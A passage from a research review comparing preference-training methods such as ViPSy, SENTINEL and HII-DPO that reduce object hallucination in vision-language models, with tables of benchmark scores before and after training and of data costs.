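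A model can improve on a description benchmark while getting worse on other tests, as RLAIF-V did. Its hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 51.3% to 8.6%, but its accuracy dropped by 11.7 points on HallusionBench and 19.5 on CV-Bench. The SENTINEL paper reports a similar fall for RLAIF-V on HallusionBench (46.9 to 35.4), as well as lower scores on two general question-answering tests.

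Nam and Jeong's most informative experiment keeps the photographs, hints and judge fixed and changes who writes the eight candidate descriptions.

| Writer of the candidates | Object HalBench, responses | AMBER Hal |
|---|---|---|
| The model in training | 4.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 21.6 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 29.6 | 25.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 30.6 | 24.3 |

This is strong evidence for using the model's own answers. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so the model being trained can't learn to tell them apart by source. But the swap changes both the preferred and rejected responses, so it's unclear which of them has to be on-policy. A strong model's worst description may also contain few errors, which would leave the smaller model little to learn from comparing the two.

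The hint also helped. When the same judge ranked descriptions the model wrote without it, the AMBER rate was 19.7%. When the hint came from cropped copies of the photograph instead of generated pictures, the rate was 11.8%, so most of the benefit doesn't require an image generator.

### Results on newer models

LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and LLaVA-1.6 from early 2024, so most of the results above come from outdated models. These results can still show how two kinds of data differ when everything else is equal, but newer models do not gain by the same amounts. Nam and Jeong also trained four newer models with ViPSy, each on pairs made from its own answers. The table gives the scores before and after training.

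| Model | Object HalBench, responses | AMBER Hal | HallusionBench | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.3 → 4.0 | 36.8 → 9.6 | 46.8 → 48.1 | 33.4 → 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.0 → 7.6 | 26.4 → 23.3 | 57.7 → 60.4 | 59.8 → 61.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 11.6 → 9.6 | 8.3 → 7.8 | 50.8 → 54.6 | 48.3 → 48.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.3 → 7.3 | 24.6 → 17.3 | 64.2 → 65.4 | 66.3 → 67.9 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 5.6 → 5.0 | 38.8 → 29.4 | 56.0 → 57.7 | 49.5 → 52.2 |

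On Qwen2.5-VL, the AMBER rate fell by 12%, compared with 74% on LLaVA-1.5. On Object HalBench, the number of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 27 to 23. The newer models start with far fewer errors on that test, which leaves little room for measurable improvement.

AMBER still leaves room for improvement. Before training, Kimi-VL hallucinated in more of its AMBER descriptions than LLaVA-1.5 did, although a smaller share of the objects it mentioned were invented (5.9% against 7.9%). This is probably because it writes longer descriptions. Training with ViPSy cut the number of descriptions with hallucinations by about a quarter for Kimi-VL and three-quarters for LLaVA-1.5, so a low starting rate doesn't fully explain the smaller gains on newer models.

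These results compare one method's scores before and after training. They include no other method trained on the same newer models and no coverage scores. VaPR's average gain of 1.5% on Qwen2.5-VL, mostly on tests of general ability, is just as modest.

Yang and colleagues, who developed HII-DPO, built a test that is hard for both older and newer models. They masked one object in each of about 800 MSCOCO photographs, keeping only photographs on which LLaVA-1.5 and several Qwen models all tended to mention the missing object. Models must describe each picture and also answer directly whether the object is visible. HII-DPO trains on pictures masked in the same way, though from a different collection, so it has an advantage on this test over methods that train on ordinary photographs.

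### The methods side by side

Developers usually give examples to show that their rejected responses are realistic, and few have measured it. Measurements of on-policy match are nearly as rare. A blank cell means there is no measurement. The effects come from different benchmarks and protocols, so they can't be used to rank the methods. All are for versions of LLaVA-1.5 except BDHS, which used LLaVA-1.6, and HII-DPO, whose figure is the largest gain its developers report.

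| Method | Realism of rejected responses | On-policy match | Cost of the data | Hallucination, before → after | Coverage, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | | | 17,000 edits by GPT-4V | AMBER Hal 34.7 → 34.3 or 36.8 → 28.7 | 51.6 → 51.3 |
| VaPR | 97% of 500 checked pairs met the criteria | | About $300 | POPE 85.9 → 85.4 (higher is better) | |
| APASI | | 68% of the model's false objects are among the top five companions of a real one | 160 minutes on eight V100 processors | Sentence-level CHAIR 51.0 → 38.1 | |
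| SeVa | | | Two answers per question from the model itself | SHR 36.7 → 34.9 | |
| BDHS, before training | | | Up to five rounds of completion per answer | MMHal-Bench 2.75 → 2.71 (higher is better) | 68.1 → 75.6 |
| HDPO | | | 22,000 pairs, partly written by GPT-4o mini | Sentence-level CHAIR 51.4 → 16.6 | 54.4 → 54.7 |
| CHAIR-DPO | | | Two answers per question and one detector | AMBER Hal 35.0 → 14.7 | 51.7 → 46.6 |
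| SENTINEL | | | Repeated sampling on 4,000 images and two detectors | Object HalBench 52.7 → 4.3 | |
| OPA-DPO | | Measured only for preferred responses | 4,800 corrections by GPT-4V | AMBER Hal 34.7 → 11.6 | 51.6 → 47.9 |
| HII-DPO | | At least 5 of 10 sampled descriptions repeat the error | Ten descriptions of each masked picture, for each model | Up to 92% lower | |
| ViPSy | | Outside models' answers raised AMBER Hal from 9.6 to 18.5 or more | Eight generated pictures and 16 model answers per photograph, and a 72-billion-parameter judge | AMBER Hal 36.8 → 9.6 | |
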